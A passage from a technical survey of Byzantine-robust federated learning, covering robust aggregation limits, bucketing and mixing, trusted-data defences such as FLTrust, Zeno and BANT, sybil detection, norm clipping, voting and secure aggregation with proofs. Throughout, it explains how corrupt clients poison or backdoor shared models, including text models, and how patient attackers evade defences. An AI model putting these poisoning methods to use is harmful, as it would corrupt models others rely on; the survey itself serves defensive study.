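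The breakdown point falls because clients without relevant data can't help the server choose between conflicting answers. Suppose three clients are training the one-weight model and one of them is corrupt. One client's data supports w = 0, another's supports w = 1,000, and the third has only examples with x = 0. The third client is honest, but its gradient is always zero, so the server can't tell which of the other two is corrupt. The two honest clients have B = 1, and one corrupt client in three is exactly the breakdown point. With B = 2, the same tie arises among six clients, four of which have only examples with x = 0. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses this kind of construction, but with clients whose losses depend slightly on the weights instead of not at all.

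Below the breakdown point, they prove that the excess error is at least

G²/(8μ) · b/(N − (2 + B²)b),

which is the floor of Ruan and colleagues with the lowest possible κ, divided by 8μ.

For convex problems, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* bounds B² by 2(L/μ − 1) in the worst case. Substituting this into the breakdown formula gives μ/(2L). If the error curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, training may be safe only while fewer than 0.5% of clients are corrupt. Many problems have a much smaller B than this bound allows. In the two-client regression, for instance, the bound on B² is 2 and the true value is 1.

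No known rule has the lowest possible κ, so existing methods are proven to work only for smaller differences between honest clients. With 10 corrupt clients out of 100, a rule with the lowest possible κ would work for B up to 2.83. The proven coefficients in the previous section give limits of 1.87 for the Huber estimator and 1.09 for the trimmed mean. Training also slows down near the limit. The guarantee of Allouah and colleagues needs about 1/(1 − κB²) times as many rounds, which is ten times as many when κB² = 0.9. They leave open whether every method must slow down this way.

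They tested the limit on handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients had images of only one digit, and between one and nine corrupt clients reversed the signs of their gradients. They trained logistic regression with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were corrupt. A perfect rule would break down at a quarter if B² were 2. These rules are not perfect, so some of the failures may be due to the rules rather than the data.

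### Averaging updates before applying a rule

If large differences between honest updates cause the error, the server can try to reduce them before it applies a robust rule. In bucketing, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly shuffles the clients in each round, divides them into buckets of s clients, averages the updates in each bucket and applies the rule to the averages.

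In the earlier example, half of the honest clients send −1 and half send +1, so one more client can decide the median. With 100 clients shuffled into buckets of two, about half of the bucket averages are 0, a quarter are −1 and a quarter are +1, so the median is almost always 0. In general, averaging honest updates in buckets of s clients divides the variance by s. Because the server reshuffles the clients every round, a client that has no influence in one round may have some in the next.

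However, one corrupt client can spoil a whole bucket. Buckets of size s can make the corrupt share s times as large, so a rule that tolerates up to half of its inputs being corrupt tolerates only a quarter of the clients being corrupt, in the worst case, when the buckets are pairs. Suppose that, of the ten clients at the start of this section, the three that report 1 are corrupt. The median without bucketing is 0, which is correct. If the server pairs the clients at random, the three corrupt clients fall into three different pairs with probability 2/3. Three of the five bucket averages are then 0.5, and so is the median.

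Karimireddy and colleagues choose the bucket size s so that the corrupt share after bucketing stays within the rule's tolerance. Krum and the geometric median then have a squared error of order α times the honest spread, which is the best possible order. At α = 20%, the geometric median can use buckets of two, but Krum can't use bucketing because its proof requires a corrupt share below a quarter.

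Allouah and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no randomness, in *Fixing by Mixing*. With the ten clients, it replaces each report with the average of the seven nearest, so each 0 stays at 0 and each 1 moves to 3/7. The median of the mixed updates is still 0. If three of the zeros are false, the answer is wrong by 3/7, as before.

Both methods can bring a poor rule closer to the limits on κ, the error floor and the breakdown point, but neither can get past them, because those limits apply to whatever the server does with the updates. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, mixing improves a rule's robustness only if the corrupted fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This threshold is 5.9% for κ = 1 and never exceeds one ninth, however large κ is. It comes from the proven bound on mixing and may be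 much too pessimistic. In the experiment on handwritten digits described in the previous section, four of 17 clients (24%) were corrupt, yet mixing raised every rule's worst result, to between 70% and 79%.

The same experiment compared mixing with bucketing. With bucketing, the worst accuracy across five attacks was between 36% and 43% for all four rules. The geometric median did worse with bucketing (40%) than without any preparation (58%). On CIFAR-10, with two of 17 clients using the small-shift attack and moderate differences between clients' data, the median and the geometric median had close to chance accuracy with bucketing. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that bucketing improved nearly every rule against nearly every attack, with five of 25 clients corrupt. Allouah and colleagues strengthened two of the attacks by optimising them, which may explain some of the difference. Bucketing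 takes less computation than mixing, though, because mixing has to compare every pair of clients.

### Honest clients that look like outliers

A robust rule can harm individual clients as well as introduce error in the average. Suppose all ten clients in the opening example are honest, but the server plans for three corrupt ones. A (b, κ)-robust rule still has to return 0, because the seven clients that reported 0 might be the only honest ones. The true average is 0.3, and the three clients that reported 1 have no influence. Ruan and colleagues cite a more general result by Yang and colleagues (2025), which is that even if nobody is corrupt, a robust rule's squared error can be b/(N − b) times the spread of the updates. A server that plans for more corrupt clients therefore has to accept a larger error when every client is honest.

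Karimireddy and colleagues measured such harm on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. Each digit was rarer than the one before, and the clients held different digits. The researchers also tested a mimic attack with equally common digits and five corrupt clients out of 25. In this attack, all the corrupt clients copy the updates of one honest client. The copied updates are genuine, so a filter has no basis for rejecting them, but that client is counted several times and the other honest clients have less influence. The table gives accuracies for clients with different data.

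| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

Without an attack, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Overall accuracy understates this failure because the other digits are rare. A client that holds only a rare digit may get a model that is useless to it. When Karimireddy and colleagues gave the clients similar data, every rule reached about 98% accuracy or more.

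Larger minibatches would have eased the similar problem in the earlier experiment, but they don't help here, because a client with only images of the digit 9 sends an unusual update whatever its batch size. Bucketing recovered much of the loss. Centred clipping avoided it almost entirely, because it shortens an unusual update but still uses it, whereas Krum may never select that client's update.

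A hospital that treats a rare disease may send an update unlike all the others because its patients are unusual, and its data may then be especially valuable. An attacker could send the same update, and the server couldn't distinguish the two from the update alone. Karimireddy and colleagues base their lower bound on this ambiguity, so a better outlier test can't avoid the bound without other information about the clients.

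### Clusters and personal models

One response is for the server to sort clients into clusters with similar updates and train a separate model for each, so that people who write in a minority dialect are no longer outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues (2019) and Sattler and colleagues (2020) for clustering methods designed to withstand outliers. In regression, the batch methods described earlier can find each sub-population's weights even when the groups aren't known in advance.

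Clustering lowers G and B within each group, but it also gives an attacker smaller targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clients use a minority dialect and 25 others, or 2.5% of the total, are corrupt. If the corrupt clients all imitate the dialect well enough to join its cluster, they make up 25 of its 75 members, or one third, which is the breakdown point for B = 1. With 50 corrupt clients, or 5% of the total, half of the cluster is corrupt and no rule can protect it. An overall corrupted fraction α is therefore reassuring only if it is well below the share of the smallest group the server wants to serve.

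Alternatively, each client can have a personal model that combines its own data with what others have learned. Take the keyboard example again, and suppose that the probability of typing "tomorrow" after "see you" averages 0.3 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A client that wants the smallest expected squared error should give the shared estimate a weight of

(0.21/m) / (0.21/m + 0.05²)

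and its own observed frequency the rest, where 0.21/m is the sampling variance of that frequency. The weight on the shared estimate is 81% for a client with 20 samples and 8% for one with 1,000.

Someone who types "tomorrow" half the time will then get an estimate that is too low by 0.16 on average with 20 samples, but by only 0.015 with 1,000. Personal models help unusual users mainly when they have plenty of data. The same weights determine how much an attack can shift each client's estimate. If corrupt clients raise the shared estimate by 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.08 for a client with 20 samples and by less than 0.01 for one with 1,000.

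The shared part of a personalised system therefore still needs protection. The smoothed distance penalty that Farhadkhani and colleagues tested protects it by limiting each client's influence on the shared model, but this also limits the influence of an honest client whose data is very different from everyone else's.

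## Defences that use trusted data, client history or limits on each client

When seven clients report 0 and three report 1, the server can't work out the honest average from the reports alone. It may have other information, such as a small trusted dataset or a record of what each client sent before. It can also limit how much any one client affects the result, without deciding which clients are honest.

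The limits in the previous section apply to servers that have only the clients' contributions, so a server with trusted data can exceed them, even when most clients are corrupt. Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because they don't fit the definition of (b, κ)-robustness and because servers often have no clean data.

### Weighting clients by their agreement with a reference set

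Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the learner has a small reference set from the target distribution. They compute each client's discrepancy dᵢ from this set (the largest gap in any classifier's error), as Konstantinov and colleagues later did for pairs of clients. The learner chooses weights qᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ qᵢdᵢ + λ·√(Σ qᵢ²/mᵢ),

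then trains on the weighted data. The first term favours clients that agree with the reference set. The other favours spreading the weight in proportion to batch size, which reduces chance error. The learner sets λ by cross-validation on the reference set.

In the solution, qᵢ is proportional to mᵢ · max(0, ν − dᵢ) for some cutoff ν. For example, if three clients of equal size have discrepancies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 and the cutoff is 0.20, their weights are 60%, 40% and zero.

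Konstantinov and Lampert split animal photographs into a reference set of 500 and 59 other groups of 500, then corrupted some of the 59 groups in one of six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring images. The task was to predict one of 85 yes-or-no attributes, which made 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. With 50 of the 59 groups corrupt, the method was clearly better than training on the reference set alone in 442 combinations and never clearly worse. Methods based on medians failed once most groups were corrupt. In another experiment, with reviews of 957 products, the gain was small. The method had an error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the reference set alone and 31.2% for all the data merged.

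None of these corruptions was an attack designed to beat the method. Discrepancy is a poor test for backdoors. If a client poisons 1% of its examples, any classifier's error on that client's data changes by at most one percentage point. But with 100 reference examples and an error of 30%, the measured error typically varies by about 4.6 points by chance.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

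Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data to judge updates. In each round the server trains on its own small dataset, just as a client would, and gets an update Δ₀. It gives client i the trust score

sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)),

where the cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and adds the weighted average to the model:

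Σ sᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

The server's update has no weight in this average. A model trained only on 100 trusted images of handwritten digits had an error of 21%, while FLTrust, which also used the clients' data, had an error of 5%. Both parts of the formula were necessary. Without the rescaling, the error rose to 94% under an attack with enlarged backdoor updates. When the server kept negative scores, the error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack.

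The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them corrupt, and 100 trusted images. The first three columns of figures are error rates. The last is the share of images with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker intended.

| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean | Attack designed for FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
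| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 75% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The attack designed for FLTrust was probably not the strongest, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. It improved each false update by about 100 small random steps, which is few for a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters. FLTrust gives a corrupt update at an angle θ to the server's update a weight of cos θ. The part of the corrupt update perpendicular to the server's is proportional to sin θ, so its weighted effect in that direction is largest at 45 degrees, where the weight is 0.71. Honest updates from small minibatches are noisy and may get much lower weights. If 80 honest clients have weights of 0.2 each and 20 corrupt clients have weights of 0.71, the corrupt clients have 47% of the total weight. The later XFED attack, which doesn't use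 the server's update, did only modest damage to FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also state a convergence theorem for any number of corrupt clients, but the guarantee is weak. It assumes that all honest clients and the server draw their data from the same distribution. A key lemma in the proof also allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, so the aggregate could point in the opposite direction.

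### Scoring updates by their effect on the error

A server can also test an update by applying it. In Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), *Zeno*, the server waits for all the updates, draws a few trusted examples and gives each update the score

E(w) − E(w + Δᵢ) − c‖Δᵢ‖²,

where E is the average error on those examples and c is a small constant. An update scores well if it reduces the error without changing the model much. The server drops the lowest-scoring updates, as many as it believes could be corrupt, and averages the rest. Because it draws the examples after the updates arrive, an attacker can't tailor its updates to them.

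Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and four trusted examples per round. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, only Zeno, of the rules tested, kept training from diverging. The theorem implies that one trusted example per round is enough, but *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) points out a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the new model's expected error on the trusted examples as its expected error on all data, although the server used those same examples to choose the updates. An update that happens to do well on the four examples is more likely to be chosen, so the scores of chosen updates tend to overstate the real improvement.

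Molodtsov and colleagues propose a method called BANT, which keeps the same trusted examples throughout and gives each client a trust score that carries over between rounds. If θᵢ = E(w) − E(w + Δᵢ) is the improvement from client i's update, the score becomes

(1 − β) · (old score) + β · max(0, θᵢ) / Σ max(0, θⱼ).

The server weights updates by these scores but ignores any update that increases the error on the trusted examples in the current round. For convex problems, BANT needs only one honest client per round. But the proven error bound doesn't shrink to zero. One part depends on how much honest clients differ, and the other falls in proportion to the number of trusted examples.

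The main medical test used heart recordings from five hospitals and 100 trusted recordings from a separate public collection. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. In the reversed-average attack, corrupt clients send the honest average multiplied by −0.5.

| Method | No attack | Wrong labels, 3 of 5 corrupt | Reversed average, 4 of 5 corrupt | Small shifts, 2 of 5 corrupt |
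|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Molodtsov and colleagues say FLTrust failed because it relies on an honest majority, but its formula doesn't require one. It should also ignore a reversed average, which points away from the honest direction. The trusted recordings may not have represented these hospitals' data well. BANT's lead is large, but none of the attacks in these tests was designed for it, and none planted a backdoor. A backdoor update that also improves ordinary predictions would score well under BANT or Zeno, because their scores are based only on the error on ordinary examples.

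### Users whom the trusted data misses

Cao and colleagues measured what happens when the trusted data is unrepresentative. In a representative sample of CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. When one class made up 40% of the trusted images, FLTrust's error under the attack designed for it rose from 20% to 27%, and at 60% the error reached 68%. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing even without an attack.

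Smaller gaps in the trusted data may exclude some users without lowering overall accuracy. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a random set of 100 trusted records includes none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a specialist hospital's update improves predictions for these patients but makes predictions for others slightly worse, BANT ignores it and Zeno ranks it low. FLTrust gives the update less weight the further its direction is from that of the server's own update, and no weight if the angle between them is 90° or more. All three methods can therefore treat the hospital like an attacker, as a median might, and adding similar hospitals doesn't help if the server ignores them too.

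With 500 trusted records, the chance that none of them includes the disease falls below 1%. But a handful of cases may be too few to outweigh the other records, and collecting a representative sample from every group of users conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. According to Cao and colleagues, Google asked employees to type on Gboard to create trusted data. Employees are easy to recruit, but their typing is unlikely to cover every dialect that Gboard's users write in.

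### Similar updates as a sign of fake clients

An attacker that runs many fake clients (sybils) usually wants them all to push the model the same way. FoolsGold, a defence introduced by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, therefore gives less influence to clients whose updates have unusually high cosine similarity to one another. It needs no trusted data and no estimate of how many clients are fake. In the paper's tests, it worked even when sybils outnumbered honest clients. It also did better than earlier defences when sybils mixed in honest data, added noise to their updates or sent poisoned updates less often.

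FoolsGold treats similar updates as a sign of fraud, which is nearly the opposite of Krum's approach of selecting the update with the closest neighbours. If all honest clients draw from the same distribution, larger batches make their updates more alike, so similarity becomes a worse sign of fraud while other robust rules become more accurate. FoolsGold therefore suits clients whose data differ. Similarity also can't expose a lone attacker, and one corrupt client is enough for model replacement.

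In principle, sybils can hide their common aim with noise. If each one sends the same vector v plus its own random vector three times as long, any two of their updates have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But when 100 such updates are averaged, the noise shrinks to 0.3 times the length of v, so the average is still mostly v.

A server can respond by adding up each client's updates over many rounds. If the sybils draw fresh noise each time, the similarity between their totals rises to 0.92 after 100 rounds. The sybils can avoid this if each one repeats its own noise vector every round. But the noise makes each update about 3.2 times as long as v, so if the server limits the length of updates, their shared push falls to about a third of what it would be without noise.

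Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation and memory, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. For 10 million phones and a model with a million parameters, storing one total per client would take about 40 terabytes.

### Reputations and patient attackers

Reputation scores keep an honest client from losing its influence after one unlucky round, but they also let an attacker build up trust and exploit it later. Molodtsov and colleagues describe this problem for BANT's carried-over scores, and for this reason they ignore harmful updates in the current round. An attacker can still avoid this check by sending updates that slightly reduce the error on the trusted data. With β = 0.1, such a client keeps 90% of its old score after one round and 35% after ten, even if its new updates add almost nothing to the score, and it could use those rounds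 to plant a backdoor.

Lowering β makes this worse, but raising it gives honest clients less protection. Molodtsov and colleagues also propose AutoBANT, which has no memory of earlier rounds and in each round chooses the weights that most reduce the error on the trusted data. In the heart-recording test, its F1 score was 0.28 with wrong labels and 0.59 with small shifts, well below BANT's.

Reputations work only if the server can track the same clients over many rounds. Hospitals can build up a record over hundreds of rounds, but most phones return too rarely, which is also why client momentum doesn't suit phones. An attacker can also abandon a fake account with a bad record and open another. The server can discourage this by giving newcomers little weight, but most honest phones would also get little weight because they would count as newcomers.

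### Limiting the length of each update

Norm clipping makes no attempt to find corrupt clients. The server shortens any update longer than a limit C to length C:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, C/‖Δᵢ‖).

It then takes the average as usual. With N clients of equal weight, b corrupt clients can move the average by at most bC/N in any direction, compared with sending zeros. Compared with the honest updates they might have sent, the change can be up to 2bC/N, because they can turn an update of length C into its opposite. Over T rounds, their direct contributions add up to at most

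T · bC/N = TαC.

Suppose that 100 clients take part in each round, one of them corrupt, and that the server clips each update to length C = 1. Without clipping, the corrupt client could move the model by a distance of 5 in one round by sending an update of length about 500. With clipping, it can move the model by at most 0.01 per round, so it needs at least 500 rounds. This bound assumes that the server weights clients equally. If the server weights them by batch size, a client can get around the limit by overstating its number of examples.

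In those 500 rounds, honest clients can undo much of the damage. If their updates remove a fraction r of the displacement in each round, the displacement levels off at about αC/r. With α = 1% and r = 10%, it never exceeds about 0.1C. But when a backdoor depends on inputs that honest clients rarely have, their updates barely correct it. With r = 0.1%, the displacement can reach 10C after a few thousand rounds. Clipping therefore defends well against a single enlarged update, but less well against an attacker that takes part in many rounds. It also does little against the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, because those false updates are about as long as honest ones.

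*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten characters grouped by writer. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients were allowed to hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs that the attacker targeted. Clipping, with or without a little added noise, made backdoors less successful without hurting overall accuracy. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of corrupt clients.

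Results on text were less encouraging. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that three backdoors in a model of Reddit comments still had success rates of 60% to 70% after clipping. Adding noise lowered two of these rates to 57% and 55%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked under clipping and noise when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a single round. Limits strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

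Noise hides an attack less well over more rounds because the attacker's shifts add up faster than the noise. Suppose the server adds noise with standard deviation zC/N to each parameter of the average. A shift of bC/N from b corrupt clients is then b/z standard deviations in the direction of the attack. After T rounds, the total shift is T times as large and the noise is √T times as large, so their ratio is √T · b/z. With z = 1, noise can hide one corrupt client in one round, but after 100 rounds the client's total shift is ten times the noise.

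Attackers have also found backdoors that need only a small change to the model. In *FTA* (2023), the server set the clipping limit to the average length of the updates, leaving out the longest and shortest. This weakened earlier backdoor attacks on three sets of images. The new attack, which uses flexible triggers, was less affected because its updates could be much shorter. On a fourth set, it took longer to work but eventually succeeded more than 98% of the time. Even so, clipping takes little computation and needs neither trusted data nor lasting client identities, and a server can use cryptographic checks to enforce it on encrypted updates.

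### Voting among separately trained models

A server can divide the clients into K groups and train a separate model on each, with no exchange between groups. The models then vote on the label of each new input. This gives a guarantee that holds no matter what corrupt clients send or how many rounds they take part in.

The proof is a matter of counting. Each corrupt client belongs to one group, so b corrupt clients can affect at most b models. Changing one vote from the leading label to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is therefore the same as it would have been without corruption whenever

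2b < n₁ − n₂.

Suppose 1,000 clients form 50 groups of 20, and 45 of the groups' models vote for one label and five for another. The lead is 40 votes, so up to 19 corrupt clients can't change the result, but 20 could force a tie. The server can compute this limit for each input, and the certificate covers backdoors as well as attacks on overall accuracy. It guarantees only that corrupt clients didn't change the winning label, which may still be wrong.

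The guarantee is weak when groups are large. Even a unanimous vote among K models can withstand fewer than K/2 corrupt clients, so the corrupt fraction of clients must be below 1/(2 × group size). This limit is 2.5% for groups of 20. If 10 million phones form 1,000 groups of 10,000, the limit is 0.005%, so fewer than 500 phones can be corrupt. Smaller groups raise the limit, but each model then learns from less data and makes more errors, and the votes are closer. Fifty hospitals in groups of five would train only ten models, which could tolerate at most four corrupt hospitals.

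The server must also assign clients to groups so that corrupt clients can't affect which group an honest client is in. Each fake account counts as another corrupt client, so the certificate gives little assurance where accounts are free. Users with unusual data face the same difficulty as before, because a group whose model serves them well has only one of the K votes.

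## Robustness when the server cannot see individual clients' contributions

A median, a filter or a trust score needs each client's contribution separately, but a contribution can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from phone keyboards. In common types of neural network, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees a phone's update can list the words its owner typed recently. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only that sum. The server therefore cannot compute most of the robust rules.

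### Three clients whose masks cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its number, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Client | Number | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 62 + 18 | 85 |
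| B | 7 | − 62 + 45 | 90 |
| C | 9 | − 18 − 45 | 46 |

The messages add up to 221, whose last two digits, 21, are the sum of 5, 7 and 9. Each message by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client holds.

The server cannot work out the median from these messages, because they would be the same if the clients held 1, 1 and 19 and had drawn the masks 0, 84 and 89. The median would then be 1 instead of 7. Any three numbers that add up to 21 fit the messages equally well, so the server cannot compute distances between clients or look for outliers either.

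Real updates have many entries, so each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a long mask. If C's phone drops out after A and B have sent their messages, the masks 18 and 45 stay in the sum. Each client therefore splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to every other client, so that enough of the remaining clients can help the server remove a missing client's masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could read it once it had removed those masks. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask. For each client, the remaining clients reveal shares of either its secret key or its second mask, never both.

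*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) reports that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server's computation took 2 seconds if no clients dropped out and 62 seconds if 10% did. A later version, SecAgg+, lets each client share masks with only a few others. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that this reduces the growth of the server's workload from N² to N log N, where N is the number of clients.

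*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the original protocol as secure even if an attacker controls a third of the phones and sees everything on the server. This guarantee covers only privacy, so those phones can still corrupt the sum.

### What the server loses

If clients send histograms weighted by batch size, their sum is the histogram of the pooled data. Secure aggregation shows the server only this sum, so the server cannot tell which client sent what, and the unavoidable error rises from order α/√m back to order α.

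Hidden contributions can also be invalid. The server can't check that a histogram's entries add up to one, so a phone with 20 samples could report a million uses of "tomorrow". In the example with three clients, C can set the total to any number by adding the right amount to its message. Model replacement works for the same reason. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their protocol didn't check inputs. They expected the server to detect an obviously absurd sum and repeat the round with other clients, but not to detect a client that doubled its values.

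### Proofs that a hidden update is within limits

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the norm of its hidden update does not exceed a limit, without revealing anything else about the update. The server can then enforce norm clipping on updates it never sees.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, add such proofs to secure aggregation in three steps:

1. Each client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, in that the server can't read the value and the client can't change it later.
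2. The client proves that the committed values respect a public limit, either on each parameter or on the length of the whole update.
3. The server checks that the masks inside the commitments add up to the total it will remove. Otherwise a client could pass the test and still spoil the sum with inconsistent masks.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any public test made up of additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the test, into shares and distributes them among the other clients, who check the proof together under the server's direction. An error-correcting code recovers the right answer even if some checkers lie, as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

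*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduces communication by using a single 256-bit commitment for a whole vector. Each proof limits the size of every entry. The paper reports the following overheads for 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, with up to 5% of clients corrupt and 5% dropping out.

| Method | Communication per client | If a client's input is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | The server can see it |
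| Secure aggregation (SecAgg+) | 1.03 MB | Nobody notices |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | Accounts differ |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | The protocol removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 1.03 MB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB | The protocol removes it |

Lycklama and colleagues say that the server in their protocol, RoFL, discards an update whose proof fails, but Bell and colleagues list RoFL among the protocols that don't work with invalid inputs. EIFFeL is far more practical with fewer clients and smaller models. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a digit classifier with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and each round took 2.4 seconds. But Bell and colleagues put its communication at 94 MB per client for 100 clients and updates with 10,000 entries, about 3,000 times the unprotected amount.

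ACORN-detect can detect a bad input but cannot remove it, so a single corrupt client can stop a training round by submitting an invalid proof. If 1% of phones are corrupt and each training round includes 500, only about 0.7% of rounds contain no corrupt phone, so attackers could stop nearly all training. In ACORN-robust, each pair of clients that share a mask commit to it separately, which lets the server spot a mismatch and exclude the client responsible. ACORN-robust needs more rounds of messages, and its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, whereas the security proof for ACORN-detect also covers a malicious server.

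ACORN's main overhead is computation on the client. The table shows the time per round on a laptop, including local training, when the length of each update is limited.

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With ACORN-detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100 s |
| Shakespeare | 818,000 | 285 s | 520 s |

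In all four cases the proof added about 0.29 milliseconds per parameter. At that rate, each client would need more than three days of computation per round for a model with a billion parameters. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower than the laptop. Communication rose by at most 5%.

### What a limit on length achieves

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the length of each client's update as a defense against backdoors in models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Without a limit, one corrupt client could insert a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 or 100. A suitable limit stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to it. It also stopped a client that took part in every round from making the model misclassify common inputs.

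The limit on update size did not stop backdoors on rare inputs. With one corrupt client in every round, a backdoor for an unusual style of the digit 7 worked half the time after 75 rounds, and a backdoor for pictures of one airline's planes worked half the time after 500. Poisoning the data was often nearly as effective as altering the update, because the limit removed the advantage of enlarging updates. Lycklama and colleagues still consider such limits valuable because an attacker rarely gets the same client into every round of a large phone network.

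The limit on the length of a client's update is 1.5 times the median length across clients. Each client reports its update's length openly, and the median remains reliable even if almost half of the reports are false. The server can therefore still apply a robust rule to a single number per client, with a small loss of privacy.

A public test can also check direction. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has each client prove that its model is close to a reference model in both distance and angle. The server trains the reference model on its own clean data, much as in FLTrust, so the method has the same weakness if that data doesn't represent some users.

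For counts, ACORN lets a client prove that it has contributed at most one unit to each of a limited number of entries. On a laptop, this takes less than 80 seconds for a million entries. The proof restores the limit on the damage from false histograms, but the server still has only pooled data. If the server already knows that a coin is roughly fair, it can do better by requiring each client with 100 tosses to prove that it counted between 40 and 60 heads. A corrupt tenth of the clients could then raise the average fraction of heads only to about 0.51. With a large vocabulary, the server would have to know which set of words to test. The filters find that set by comparing clients, which the server cannot do with pooled data.

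General-purpose cryptography can compute medians and filters on hidden data too, but Lycklama and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to be practical when all the clients run the computation together. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, even combining the checks and the sum this way would require multiplications in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters, and each multiplication generally requires a round of communication.

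### Two servers that do not collude

A client can split its update between two servers instead of masking it. To contribute the number 7, it might send 62 to one server and 45 to the other. These add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and combining the two totals in the same way gives the sum of all the clients' numbers. Neither server learns anything about a client's number unless the two combine their shares of it.

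*Prio* (2017) uses this method with two or more servers and adds a proof that each client's input is valid. The client splits its proof in the same way, and the servers check it by exchanging a few hundred bytes. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using ordinary zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. In a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, each client needed 26 milliseconds of computation.

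Privacy requires at least one server to be honest, but the proofs are reliable only if all the servers are. A dishonest server could let false data through even though it couldn't read honest clients' data. Using several servers may also be the most realistic way to compute a median or a filter on hidden updates, because only a few powerful machines have to communicate. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a fast general-purpose protocol for three parties that could run on such servers.

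The obstacle is finding an independent operator for the second server. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a second company would have to do as much computation as the first and would agree only if it also wanted the model, which they consider unrealistic for federated learning. This is less of a problem for surveys and other simple statistics, where the second server does little computation. Hospitals could presumably find a university or public body they all trust to run it.

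### Robust rules on group sums

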